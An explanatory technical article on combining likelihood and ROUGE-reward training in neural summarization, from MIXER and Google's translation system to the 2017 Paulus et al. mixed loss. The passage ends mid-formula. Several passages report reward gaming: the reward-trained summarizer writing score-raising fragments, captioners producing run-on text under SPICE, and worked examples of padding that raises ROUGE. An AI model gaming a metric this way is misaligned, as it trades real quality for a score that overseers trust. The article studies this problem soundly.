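# Mixed likelihood and ROUGE-reward training in abstractive summarization

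## Training a summarizer by likelihood and scoring it by ROUGE

Mixed likelihood and ROUGE-reward training is a method for training neural networks to write summaries. The network learns partly by imitating human-written summaries and partly by trial and error, with a word-overlap score called ROUGE as the reward. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced the version that spread through research on news summarization. Developers who later trained language models on human preferences had a similar problem with text that scored well but read badly, and some of their remedies resemble the one in the 2017 paper.

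An extractive summarizer copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an abstractive summarizer writes the summary in newly generated words. Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2020) note in *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that extractive methods are fairly simple and can produce grammatical sentences, since a person has already written them. An abstractive system has to construct its sentences word by word and can make grammatical errors.

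The abstractive systems of this period were mostly encoder-decoder networks. The encoder turns the article into a list of numerical vectors, one for each token (a word, a number or a punctuation mark). The decoder produces the summary from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the article and the words produced so far. The program picks a word, often the most probable one, and feeds it back into the decoder for the next step, until the decoder outputs an end marker or the summary reaches a length limit. Most of these networks have an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the article more weight than others at each step. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence about a World Cup match, which a good system might shorten to "France beat Argentina 4-3 to enter quarter-finals." To produce the word "beat", which does not occur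 in the original, the decoder should put most of its weight on the phrase "a thrilling 4-3 win".

Early neural summarizers shortened single sentences to headlines. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset made it possible to study longer summaries. It pairs news articles with human-written, multi-sentence highlights. Researchers train and score systems against these highlights, which are called reference summaries. Paulus and colleagues used a version with about 312,000 article-summary pairs. They trained on 287,113 of these and kept the rest for validation and testing. They cut articles at 800 tokens and summaries at 100, which left averages of 632 and 53 tokens. A decoder has considerably more room for error in a 53-token summary than in a ten-word headline.

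### The likelihood loss

The usual way to train such a network is to adjust its parameters so that the reference summary becomes more probable. Write $x$ for the article and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_n$ for the tokens of the reference. The likelihood loss, also known as the cross-entropy or maximum-likelihood loss, is

$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{1:t-1}),$$

where $y^*_{1:t-1}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $t$.

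Each reference token adds a penalty to the loss, which is larger when the network gives that token a lower probability. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is zero only if the network gives every reference token a probability of one. Every term is a smooth function of the network's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce the loss in small steps.

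The formula conditions the prediction at step $t$ on the preceding words of the reference, even if the network would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. At test time there is no reference, so the network continues from its own output. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this mismatch exposure bias. During training the network only continues human-written text, so it has never had to continue from its own mistakes, and one mistake can lead to another.

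A partial remedy, called scheduled sampling, is to replace some of the true preceding words with the network's own predictions during training. Ranzato and colleagues criticize it because the target at each position is still the reference word for that position, even when the words before it have changed. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk", the next target is the fifth reference word, "walk", so training pushes the network to write "walk" a second time. Paulus and colleagues used a mild form of the technique, feeding back the network's own previous word a quarter of the time, so even their likelihood-trained model did not use pure teacher forcing.

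Paulus and colleagues give two reasons why a low likelihood loss need not bring a high ROUGE score. The first is exposure bias, and the second is that an article has many acceptable summaries, which differ in wording and sentence order. The likelihood loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns to the tokens of one summary, the reference. If those probabilities stayed the same, the network could shift probability from a good paraphrase to a poor one without changing the loss.

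### What ROUGE counts

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure word overlap between a generated summary and a reference. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) presented it as a free software package for evaluating summaries automatically. Three of the scores are relevant here. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

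Each count yields a recall (its share of the reference), a precision (its share of the generated summary) and an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. Paulus and colleagues report F1. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

- Reference: "Heavy snow closed the airport and delayed forty flights." (9 words)
- Candidate: "The airport closed after heavy snow." (6 words)

The candidate shares five words with the reference, "the", "airport", "closed", "heavy" and "snow", so ROUGE-1 recall is 5/9, precision is 5/6 and F1 is 0.67. The reference has eight adjacent word pairs and the candidate has five. They share two, "the airport" and "heavy snow", so ROUGE-2 recall is 2/8, precision is 2/5 and F1 is 0.31. The longest common subsequence has only two words, because the candidate mentions the airport before the snow and the reference mentions it after. ROUGE-L recall is therefore 2/9,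 precision is 2/6 and F1 is 0.27. The candidate is a good sentence, but its ROUGE-L score is low because of its word order.

Adding two stray fragments to the end gives "The airport closed after heavy snow. And. Forty." If we ignore punctuation and treat each text as a single string of words, the common subsequence grows to four words, "heavy snow and forty".

| Score | Candidate | Candidate with "And. Forty." |
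|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Adding words to the end of a summary can double its ROUGE-L recall while making the text worse. Recall never falls as a result, because the longest common subsequence cannot shrink and the reference stays the same length. F1 offers some protection because useless words lower precision, but not much. Extra words raise ROUGE-L F1 whenever the fraction of them that lengthens the common subsequence is more than half the current F1. For example, a summary with an F1 of 0.40 scores higher if one added word in four lengthens the subsequence.

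Training on ROUGE can produce this kind of text. Paulus and colleagues print a summary from a model that they trained first by likelihood and then on ROUGE-L alone. The article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The summary opens with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." An isolated "In" and an isolated "And" follow. This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00. The likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article is flawed but consists mostly of sentences, and it scores 41.58.

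ROUGE is sensitive to fluency, but only weakly. Lin claims in his presentation that the versions based on two or more adjacent words estimate fluency, and in the table above ROUGE-2 F1 falls when the fragments are added. But if the added fragment is "Forty flights.", which contains a matching pair, ROUGE-2 F1 rises from 0.31 to 0.40. ROUGE-L is sensitive to word order over longer distances, though matching the order in one reference is not the same as being grammatical. Lin compares "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" with the reference "police killed the gunman". The two candidates tie on shared words and on shared pairs, but ROUGE-L recall is 3/4 for the faithful one and 2/4 for the reversed one.

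Lin's evidence for ROUGE also concerned content. He correlated the average scores of summarization systems with human ratings of coverage, or how much of the important content a summary conveyed. For 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference each, the correlation for ROUGE-L was 0.83 on data from 2001 and 0.99 on data from 2002. For 100-word summaries of multiple documents, it was between 0.49 and 0.62. These systems took part in evaluations between 2001 and 2003, long before anyone trained a neural summarizer on ROUGE. The correlations are a reason to trust ROUGE as a measure of such systems, but they are weak evidence about what it measures after a network has been trained for thousands of steps to raise it.

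### Training on a score without a gradient

ROUGE cannot be used directly as the loss in gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. Suppose the decoder gives "airport" a probability of 0.60 and "runway" 0.40, and a small change in the parameters moves these to 0.59 and 0.41. "Airport" is still the most probable word, so the summary and its ROUGE score stay the same and the derivative is zero. If a larger change makes "runway" more probable, the summary changes and the score jumps, and the derivative does not exist at the jump.

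The average ROUGE score of summaries sampled at random from the network does change smoothly with the network's parameters. This average is the sum of every possible summary's score multiplied by its probability, which has too many terms to compute directly. Ranzato and colleagues give the number of possible outputs as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the output length. For a 53-token summary and the 50,000-word output vocabulary of Paulus and colleagues, that is about $10^{249}$.

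REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of this average from samples. It belongs to the policy-gradient methods of reinforcement learning, which treat the network as a policy that chooses actions (here, words) and receives a reward at the end. For each article the program samples a summary $y^s$ from the network, computes its reward $r(y^s)$, subtracts a baseline $b$, and uses the difference to scale the gradient of the summary's log-probability:

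$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\bigl(r(y^s) - b\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^s \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. A step of gradient descent on this loss, the reward loss, makes the sampled summary more probable if it scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below. The formula rests on an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the impossible sum over all summaries into an average over samples. The reward enters only as a multiplier and nobody has to differentiate it, so any score will serve, whether it is ROUGE, a translation metric or a human rating.

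The baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. ROUGE scores are never negative, so without a baseline, training would push up the probability of almost every sample, only more strongly for good samples than for bad ones. One sample per article would then give a very erratic estimate of the gradient. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero, so the baseline's contribution averages to zero. A well-chosen baseline can also make individual estimates much less variable. Ranzato and colleagues, for instance, trained a small regression model to predict the reward and used its prediction as the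 baseline.

In the snow example, with ROUGE-L F1 as the reward, if the network samples the version with the fragments (0.47) and the baseline is 0.27, the difference is +0.20. The update then raises the probability of the whole sampled text, because the same +0.20 multiplies the gradient for "the airport closed", for "and" and for "forty". Ranzato and colleagues observe that the update has almost the same form as a step of likelihood training, with the sampled words in place of the correct ones, so here a text that ends in fragments takes the place of a human-written summary.

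REINFORCE also needs a reasonably good network to start from. A network with random parameters gives roughly equal probability to every word in its vocabulary, which had about 10,000 words in the experiments of Ranzato and colleagues, so it almost never samples a summary worth reinforcing. They could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. After likelihood training, a good language model on one of their datasets was effectively choosing among roughly 50 words at each step. Experiments in this literature therefore start with likelihood training, even when they later drop the likelihood loss and train on the reward alone.

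A low likelihood loss does not guarantee a high ROUGE score, and a network can raise its ROUGE score by writing fragments that readers would reject. Paulus and colleagues argued that a language model, which measures how probable each word is given the words before it, captures readability better than ROUGE does. The likelihood loss already trains such a model, conditioned on the article, so they kept it during reinforcement learning and minimized a weighted sum of the likelihood and reinforcement learning losses.

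## First mixtures of likelihood and reward, 2015 and 2016

Before 2017, researchers combined the two losses in headline writing, machine translation, image captioning and dialogue, mostly because reward training was hard to start and often unstable. The likelihood loss helped with both problems. Poor readability came up less often, and the researchers who encountered it changed the reward instead.

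### MIXER

Earlier users of REINFORCE in computer vision and speech recognition had simply trained a network by likelihood and then switched to the reward. Ranzato and colleagues report that text generation needed a gentler transition. They called their method MIXER, short for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. It has three steps:

1. Train the network on the likelihood loss alone, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on headlines and 25 on translation.
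2. For a reference of $T$ tokens, keep the likelihood loss on the first $T - \Delta$ tokens, while the network reads the reference words. For the last $\Delta$ tokens, let the network continue with words sampled from its own predictions, compute the reward at the end, and train those words with REINFORCE. Do this for five epochs. The best value of $\Delta$ was 2 for headlines and 3 for translation.
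3. Shorten the likelihood part to $T - 2\Delta$ tokens, train for another five epochs, and repeat until REINFORCE covers the whole text.

For the nine-word reference "Heavy snow closed the airport and delayed forty flights", with $\Delta = 2$, the network first receives the words through "delayed" and generates only the last two, perhaps "many flights". In the next stage it receives "Heavy snow closed the airport" and generates four words. The first samples trained with the reward are short continuations of human text, so a bad sample can have only one or two wrong words.

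Ranzato and colleagues cut headlines at 15 words. With $\Delta = 2$, the part trained with likelihood shrinks two words at a time from 13 to one, which takes seven stages of five epochs each, or 35 epochs. At the same settings, a 100-token news summary would need about 50 stages and 250 epochs, so anyone applying MIXER to longer summaries would have to find a new schedule.

The reward for headlines was ROUGE-2 recall. For translation and captions it was BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, which combines the precision of one- to four-word sequences and penalizes outputs that are too short. The headline data were about 179,000 pairs of a news article's first sentence and its headline. The translation data were about 153,000 German-English sentence pairs from subtitles of TED talks. The scores in the table come from a decoder that picks the most probable word at every step.

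| Task and score | Likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, scheduled sampling, which exposes the network to its own words but uses no reward, achieved most of MIXER's gain over likelihood training. In headline generation, scheduled sampling lowered the score while MIXER raised it by more than three points, so the reward itself seems to have mattered for that task.

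The gain on headlines was partly specific to the score used as the reward. Ranzato and colleagues also trained a version with BLEU as the reward and measured every headline model on both scores. Training on BLEU raised BLEU from the likelihood-trained model's 8.16 to 9.32, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered it to 5.80. One possible cause is that BLEU penalizes superfluous words and ROUGE-2 recall does not. The model trained on BLEU still had a higher ROUGE-2, at 15.1, than the likelihood-trained model.

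Ranzato and colleagues did not ask people to rate the headlines, but they print some examples. "Russian official reports fourth bird flu" is odd but readable. "u.s. envoy says no decision to military action against iraq" is missing a verb. The likelihood-trained model's headlines have similar faults, and there are too few examples to tell whether the reward made the writing better or worse.

### Trouble with the schedule

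Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) soon adopted MIXER's split by position in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, to train a chatbot that would say "I don't know" less often. They applied the likelihood loss to the first $L$ tokens of a reply and the reward loss to the rest, and gradually reduced $L$ to zero.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, found MIXER "very sensitive" to the form of its schedule, the learning rate and a setting of the baseline estimator. They think the mixing compensates for the way MIXER credits every sampled word with the reward of the whole text. Liu and colleagues instead estimated the value of each word separately, by sampling several random continuations from the network after that word, scoring the completed captions and averaging the scores. They still started from a likelihood-trained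 network, but then dropped the likelihood loss entirely.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods with a reward that combined four captioning scores. On one of these, CIDEr, which measures overlap with several reference captions, the network trained on likelihood alone scored 0.947. MIXER scored 0.924 with its original optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) and 0.991 with a different optimizer and careful tuning. The new method scored 1.013. The best MIXER curve in their plots came from ten runs with different settings, while their own method needed only one run. Since a well-tuned MIXER nearly caught up, their complaint is about effort and reliability. The MIXER schedule they describe was also much coarser than the original. It went from full likelihood training to six likelihood words and then to none, and some of the instability may have come from those large steps.

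Rennie and colleagues found the schedule unnecessary for captions. Training on the reward for the whole sentence straight after likelihood training was faster and gave equal or better results. In one of their networks, MIXER without its schedule raised CIDEr from 97.9 to 112.9 (on a scale 100 times larger than that of Liu and colleagues). This is consistent with the observation of Ranzato and colleagues that a hybrid loss without a schedule cannot get training going from random parameters, because Rennie and colleagues began with a trained network. It does count against the stronger claim that pretraining is not enough. But captions are about as short as headlines, and switching all at once may be harder for a network that generates texts of 50 words or more.

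Liu and colleagues also had a problem with readability. They tried a reward called SPICE, which converts a caption into a graph of objects and their relations and compares it with the graph of the reference captions. Syntax has little effect on the SPICE score, and the network learned to write captions that began, for example, "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street with" and continued in the same way. They then added CIDEr to the reward with equal weight, rather than bringing back the likelihood loss, and called the sum SPIDEr.

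Human raters then judged captions for 492 images. They found 38 percent of the likelihood-trained network's captions acceptable, and a significantly higher share of the SPIDEr-trained network's. That share was also four percentage points higher than for a network trained on a combination of four standard scores, although the SPIDEr-trained network did worse on those scores. So reward training could produce text that readers preferred without a continuing likelihood loss, at least for one-sentence captions and with a reward that took some account of syntax.

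Li and colleagues also used the reward to protect fluency. After the stage with the MIXER schedule, they had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other and rewarded replies that were easy to answer, added something new and fitted the conversation. They worried that a reply could earn a high reward and still be ungrammatical or incoherent, so they gave half the reward's weight to a coherence term, which included the log-probability of the reply under a separate network trained only by likelihood. Unlike a likelihood loss, which is computed on human-written replies, this score is computed on the chatbot's own replies. Later methods for training language models on human preferences include a similar penalty.

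### A fixed weighted sum

The alternative to a schedule is to add the two losses with a constant weight, as Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) did for translation in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*. They trained a second network, the critic, to predict the translation network's expected score after each possible next word, and used these predictions in place of the single reward at the end. In preliminary experiments, training on the critic's predictions alone could lead the translation network to put almost all its probability on one word at each step too early in training, which shrank the gradients towards zero. They added a weighted likelihood gradient to counter this. The likelihood gradient does not depend on what the network samples, so it can still raise the probability of words that the network has stopped producing.

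Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, used a weighted sum of likelihood and reward on a much larger scale. They first trained a network with eight encoder and eight decoder layers on the likelihood loss alone until it stopped improving, then refined it on the weighted sum. For English-French, the first stage took about six days on 96 graphics processors and the second about three more days.

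BLEU is a poor reward for a single sentence because it was designed for a whole test set. It multiplies the precisions for sequences of different lengths, so it is zero for any sentence without a matching four-word sequence. Wu and colleagues replaced it with GLEU, which counts all sequences of one to four tokens, computes their recall and precision, and takes the smaller. Both fractions have the number of matches as their numerator, so GLEU is the number of matches divided by the number of sequences in the longer text.

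In the snow example, the reference contains 30 such sequences and the candidate "The airport closed after heavy snow" contains 18. They share seven (five single words and two pairs), so GLEU is 7/30, or 0.23. Adding "And. Forty." brings the matches to nine and GLEU to 0.30, if we ignore punctuation again. Taking the minimum prevents a network from raising its score by endless padding, but a translation shorter than the reference can still gain from stray matching words.

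The program samples 15 translations of each sentence and subtracts their average score as the baseline, so unlike MIXER, it doesn't need to fit a regression model.

Wu and colleagues then maximized the sum

$$O_{mixed} = \alpha \, O_{ML} + O_{RL},$$

where $O_{ML}$ is the log-probability of the human translations, $O_{RL}$ is the expected reward, and $\alpha$ was typically 0.017. They say that they added the likelihood term "to further stabilize training", and they do not mention fluency. The weights can also be written as shares that add up to one, with $\gamma$, the mixing weight, as the share of the reward and $1 - \gamma$ as the share of the likelihood. Dividing by $1 + \alpha$ gives $\gamma = 1/1.017$, or about 0.983.

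A likelihood share of under two percent may not be negligible, because the two quantities have different scales. GLEU lies between zero and one, while the log-probability is a sum over all the tokens in a sentence. Wu and colleagues report a loss of about 1.46 per token for a likelihood-trained English-French model, or about 36 for a sentence of 25 tokens. Multiplying 36 by the weight of 0.017 gives 0.6, which is comparable to the reward. This is only a rough indication, because the effect on training depends on the gradients and not on these totals. We can infer little about the influence of the likelihood term from a mixing weight unless we know the units of both losses.

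MIXER applies only one of the losses to each position in the text at any time. The reward is applied to the last words first, then to earlier ones, until the likelihood loss is gone. In the final stage, the loss favors human-written text only through its overlap with the reward, so the network stays fluent only as far as the effects of its earlier training last. The weighted sum applies both losses at every update, with the likelihood loss computed on the human translation, the reward loss on sampled translations, and a constant weight $\alpha$. A change that raises the reward slightly but makes human translations much less probable worsens the total, so training tends to avoid it. The weighted sum also replaces MIXER's schedule with a single number. The 2017 summarization loss has the same form, though Paulus and colleagues gave readability as their reason for using it.

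### What Google's reward step achieved

The table shows the results before and after the reward step. Each single-model score is the average of eight training runs, and each ensemble combines eight networks into one translator.

| Measure | Likelihood only | After the reward step |
|---|---|---|
| English-French, single model, BLEU | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English-German, single model, BLEU | 24.67 | 24.60 |
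| English-French, ensemble, BLEU | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English-German, ensemble, BLEU | 26.20 | 26.30 |
| English-French, ensemble, human score (0 to 6) | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The English-French score rose by almost a full point. The English-German single model scored slightly lower on the test set, although it had gained about 0.4 points on the development data that Wu and colleagues used to decide when to stop training.

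Part of the English-French gain could also be achieved without reinforcement learning. The system translates by beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step instead of only the most probable one. Wu and colleagues adjusted the search so that it would not favor short translations or skip parts of the source sentence. On the English-French development data, these adjustments raised the likelihood-trained model's score from 30.3 to 31.4, but the reward-trained model's only from 32.0 to 32.2. This reduced the advantage of reward training from 1.7 points to 0.8. Wu and colleagues explain that the reward had already taught the model to cover the whole sentence, since GLEU falls if a translation leaves something out or adds too much.

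Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences. A 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, and a 4 meant that the translation kept most of the meaning but might have grammar mistakes. Human translations averaged 4.82, and an older phrase-based system averaged 3.87. The reward step raised the ensemble's BLEU by 0.81 but barely changed its average rating, which went from 4.46 to 4.44.

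Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which may all be true: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match translation quality as people perceive it. The likelihood-trained ensemble scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher than the phrase-based system. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would correspond to about 0.14 rating points. This is a loose estimate because the two kinds of system make different errors, but an effect of that size could easily go undetected in noisy ratings. The ratings were noisy. For example, Wu and colleagues print a translation that received a 6 despite grammatical mistakes and a changed meaning.

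The experiment provides even less evidence about the likelihood term. Wu and colleagues do not report a model refined on the reward alone, so we cannot tell whether the term prevented a fall in quality or made no difference. The rating scale also combines meaning and grammar, so a small loss of fluency could have canceled out a small gain in accuracy.

Wu and colleagues write that this result cast doubt on whether the reward step improved the translations or only their BLEU scores, so they left the step out of their experiments on Google's own production data. With likelihood training alone, their system closed 58 to 87 percent of the gap in human ratings between the phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the language pair.

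## The 2017 mixed loss for summarization, step by step

Paulus and colleagues used the same kind of weighted sum as Google's translation system, but applied it to summaries of about 50 tokens, hoping to keep them readable. They compared the score of a single sampled summary with a baseline, the score of the summary the network produces when it always picks the most probable word. Wu and colleagues had instead used the average score of 15 sampled translations as the baseline.

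### Self-critical training

Rennie and colleagues devised this baseline for image captions and called the method self-critical sequence training. For each article, the program generates two summaries. It writes the sampled summary $y^s$ by drawing each word at random according to the network's probabilities, so a word with probability 0.4 comes up four times in ten. It writes the greedy summary $\hat{y}$ by taking the most probable word at every step. It then computes the score $r$ of each against the reference, and the reward loss is

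$$L_{rl} = \bigl(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\bigr) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x).$$

This is the REINFORCE loss with the greedy summary's score as the baseline, so training makes a sampled summary more probable if it scores higher than the greedy one and less probable if it scores lower. If the two scores are equal, this loss has zero gradient.

The greedy score can serve as a baseline because it does not depend on which words the model sampled. It requires one extra run of the decoder and no second network to predict rewards. In captioning experiments by Rennie and colleagues, the average CIDEr score over four training runs was 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy one, so most of the benefit came from having a baseline at all.

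The greedy baseline has a drawback early in training. Rennie and colleagues found that most sampled captions at first scored well below the greedy caption, and that the gradients in the first epoch were noisier than with a learned baseline. Most early updates therefore make a sampled text less probable without showing the network what to write instead. This is probably worse for summaries, since a random sample has more chances to go wrong in 50 words than in ten. A likelihood loss gives the network a good text to imitate at every update, whatever it has sampled.

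### The argument from language modeling

The full training objective is

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1 - \gamma) L_{ml},$$

where $\gamma$ is the mixing weight and $L_{ml}$ is the likelihood loss on the reference summary. Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984. They observe that researchers usually evaluate language models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average likelihood loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. Since the likelihood loss trains a language model conditioned on the article, they hypothesized that keeping it would help the network write more natural summaries.

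The argument has a gap because $L_{ml}$ scores only the reference, whereas a language model can score the fluency of any text, including the network's own summary. Paulus and colleagues describe $L_{ml}$ as predicting each token from the "previously predicted sequence", but the preceding tokens in their formula come from the human-written summary. The network can therefore write a garbled summary without directly increasing the likelihood loss. Any improvement in fluency has to come indirectly, through the parameters that determine the probabilities of both human text and the network's own text.

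The summary about Jenson Button shows how this could work. The model trained on the reward alone wrote "Lewis Hamilton has.", where the reference continues with "out-qualified". If this had been a training article, the likelihood loss would have raised the probability of "out-qualified" after "Lewis Hamilton has" and lowered the probability of every other word, including the period. Human-written summaries contain many sentences in which a verb follows "has" and hardly any that end with "has", so training on them should make this kind of break less likely in summaries of other articles too.

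But the reward-only summary goes on to a string of isolated periods and single words. No reference contains anything similar, so the likelihood loss provides almost no training for such a context. It can make the first mistake less likely, but it does little to teach the network to recover from one. This weakness, which Ranzato and colleagues had called exposure bias, exists even when the likelihood loss is used alone.

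### One training step

Training has two stages. In the first, Paulus and colleagues minimize the likelihood loss alone, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 50 articles. They keep the best parameters and start the second stage from there, with the same batch size and a learning rate of 0.0001. Each update in the second stage then goes as follows:

1. The encoder reads an article.
2. The decoder reads the reference summary word by word, and the program adds up the negative log-probabilities of the reference tokens. This gives $L_{ml}$.
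3. The decoder writes a sampled summary, and the program records the log-probability of each word.
4. The decoder writes a greedy summary.
5. The program computes the ROUGE-L F1 score of both summaries against the reference. The difference between the scores, multiplied by the log-probability from step 3, gives $L_{rl}$.
6. The program combines the two losses with the weights 0.9984 and 0.0016, computes the gradient over the batch of 50 articles, and changes all the network's parameters slightly.

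The scores in step 5 are constants, so the gradient passes only through the log-probabilities from steps 2 and 3. The greedy summary affects the update only through its score.

Both stages use Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients. Multiplying the whole mixed loss by ten would therefore hardly change the updates, so the ratio between the two weights matters much more than their absolute size. The tenfold lower learning rate keeps the steps in the second stage small.

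Pltrdy, a programmer on the forum of OpenNMT, an open-source translation toolkit, tried to rebuild the system. The post, *About "A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization"*, describes two runs of the decoder per update instead of three. One run takes the reference summary as input, with a quarter of the words replaced by the network's own predictions. The other produces the sampled summary. The greedy summary seems to consist of the most probable word at each position in the first run. If so, it is not a true greedy summary, because the decoder predicted most of its words from the correct preceding words. Its score would be too high, and too many samples would count as failures. This mistake is easy to make because the paper's formulas look almost the same in both versions.

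### Other protections against bad text

The likelihood term was one of several measures against bad text in this system. Most of the others targeted repetition, because encoder-decoder networks of the time often repeated the same phrase in longer summaries.

Paulus and colleagues changed the attention mechanism in two ways. First, the model divides each article word's attention score by the sum of that word's scores at earlier steps, which reduces the weight of parts of the article that the decoder has already used. Suppose two words have scores of 8 and 2 at the first step, which gives them 80 and 20 percent of the attention. If their raw scores are the same at the second step, the model divides 8 by 8 and 2 by 2, and each word gets half. Second, intra-decoder attention lets the decoder attend to its own earlier internal states, so at every step it can use information about what it has already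 written.

The scheduled sampling during likelihood training also gave the decoder some practice in continuing from its own output.

At test time, the program prevents the summary from repeating any three-word sequence. If a partial summary already includes "the Bahrain Grand" and now ends in "the Bahrain", the program sets the probability of "Grand" to zero. Paulus and colleagues justify this rule by noting that reference summaries almost never repeat a three-word sequence. They do not use it in training, so the greedy summary may repeat itself there. They also produce their final summaries with a beam search that keeps five partial summaries, so the greedy baseline in training only approximates the system's real output.

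The ban may have hidden much repetition. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) trained a smaller network on the same mixed loss with the same $\gamma$, but left out the ban to see how much the network repeated itself. On CNN/Daily Mail, 67 percent of the five-word sequences in its summaries were repeats. Their network also lacked the special attention mechanisms, so the figure does not apply directly to the 2017 system, but it suggests that a small likelihood term does not prevent repetition.

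Paulus and colleagues first tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence, so they settled on ROUGE-L. Rennie and colleagues had a related problem with captions, where fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for much of the gain in the score. They solved it by treating the end marker as a word when computing the reward, so a caption that stops after "with a" has an end marker in the wrong place and loses most of the benefit. Paulus and colleagues describe no such change to ROUGE, and they relied on the likelihood term to keep sentences whole.

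The three models, trained on likelihood, on reward and on the mixture, all started from the same kind of likelihood training and used the ban on repeated sequences. The reward-only model still produced fragments.

### How strong a weight of 0.0016 is

As with Google's small weight on the likelihood, the effect of 0.0016 depends on the gradients. Just before the decoder computes its probabilities, it assigns a raw score to each word in the vocabulary. Rennie and colleagues give the gradient of the reward loss with respect to these raw scores at step $t$:

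$$\bigl(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\bigr)\,\bigl(p_t - 1_{y^s_t}\bigr).$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of word probabilities, and $1_{y^s_t}$ is a list with a one for the sampled word and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the likelihood loss, $p_t - 1_{y^*_t}$, has the same form but uses the reference word instead of the sampled word and has no reward factor. The mixed loss therefore multiplies the sampled-word term by $\gamma\,(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y}))$ and the reference-word term by $1 - \gamma$.

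The following calculations are not in Paulus and colleagues' paper. If ROUGE runs from zero to one and the sample beats the greedy summary by 0.05, the reward coefficient is 0.9984 × 0.05, or about 0.05. That is about 31 times the likelihood coefficient, which is 0.0016. The two coefficients are equal when the scores differ by about 0.0016.

Such a small difference is rare. If both summaries and the reference have 53 tokens, and we treat each as a single string, one more matching word raises ROUGE-L F1 by 1/53, or about 0.019, which is twelve times the difference at which the coefficients are equal. The likelihood coefficient is therefore larger than the reward coefficient almost only when the two summaries have the same score. Ties probably become more common during training, because a network that puts most of its probability on one word at each step will often sample its own greedy summary.

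The coefficients exaggerate the imbalance, however, because the rest of each gradient also differs in size. The network tends to assign high probability to the words it samples, but low probability to many of the words in a human-written summary. The size of the second factor is 0.1 for a sampled word with probability 0.9, and 0.9 for a reference word with probability 0.1. The pushes on these two words are then about 0.005 and 0.0014, a ratio of 3.5 to 1.

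The likelihood gradient is also more consistent because it always raises the probability of the reference word. The reward gradient can raise a word's probability in one sample and lower it in the next, depending on the rest of the summary. Suppose a word has no real effect on the score and the difference is +0.05 or −0.05 at random. The average of these differences shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. After about 970 samples, or 20 batches, its typical size has fallen to that of the likelihood coefficient, which stays constant. One pass through the training data takes about 5,700 batches.

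Some words do have a real effect on the score, and there the reward gradient does not average out. Consider a word $a$ in a given context. Let $p_a$ be its probability, $q_a$ the share of human-written summaries that use it at this point, and $A_a$ its average advantage, meaning how much higher the reward is when the network picks $a$ than it is on average in this context. If the context is equally common in references and samples, an average update changes the raw score of the word in proportion to

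$$\gamma\, p_a A_a + (1 - \gamma)(q_a - p_a).$$

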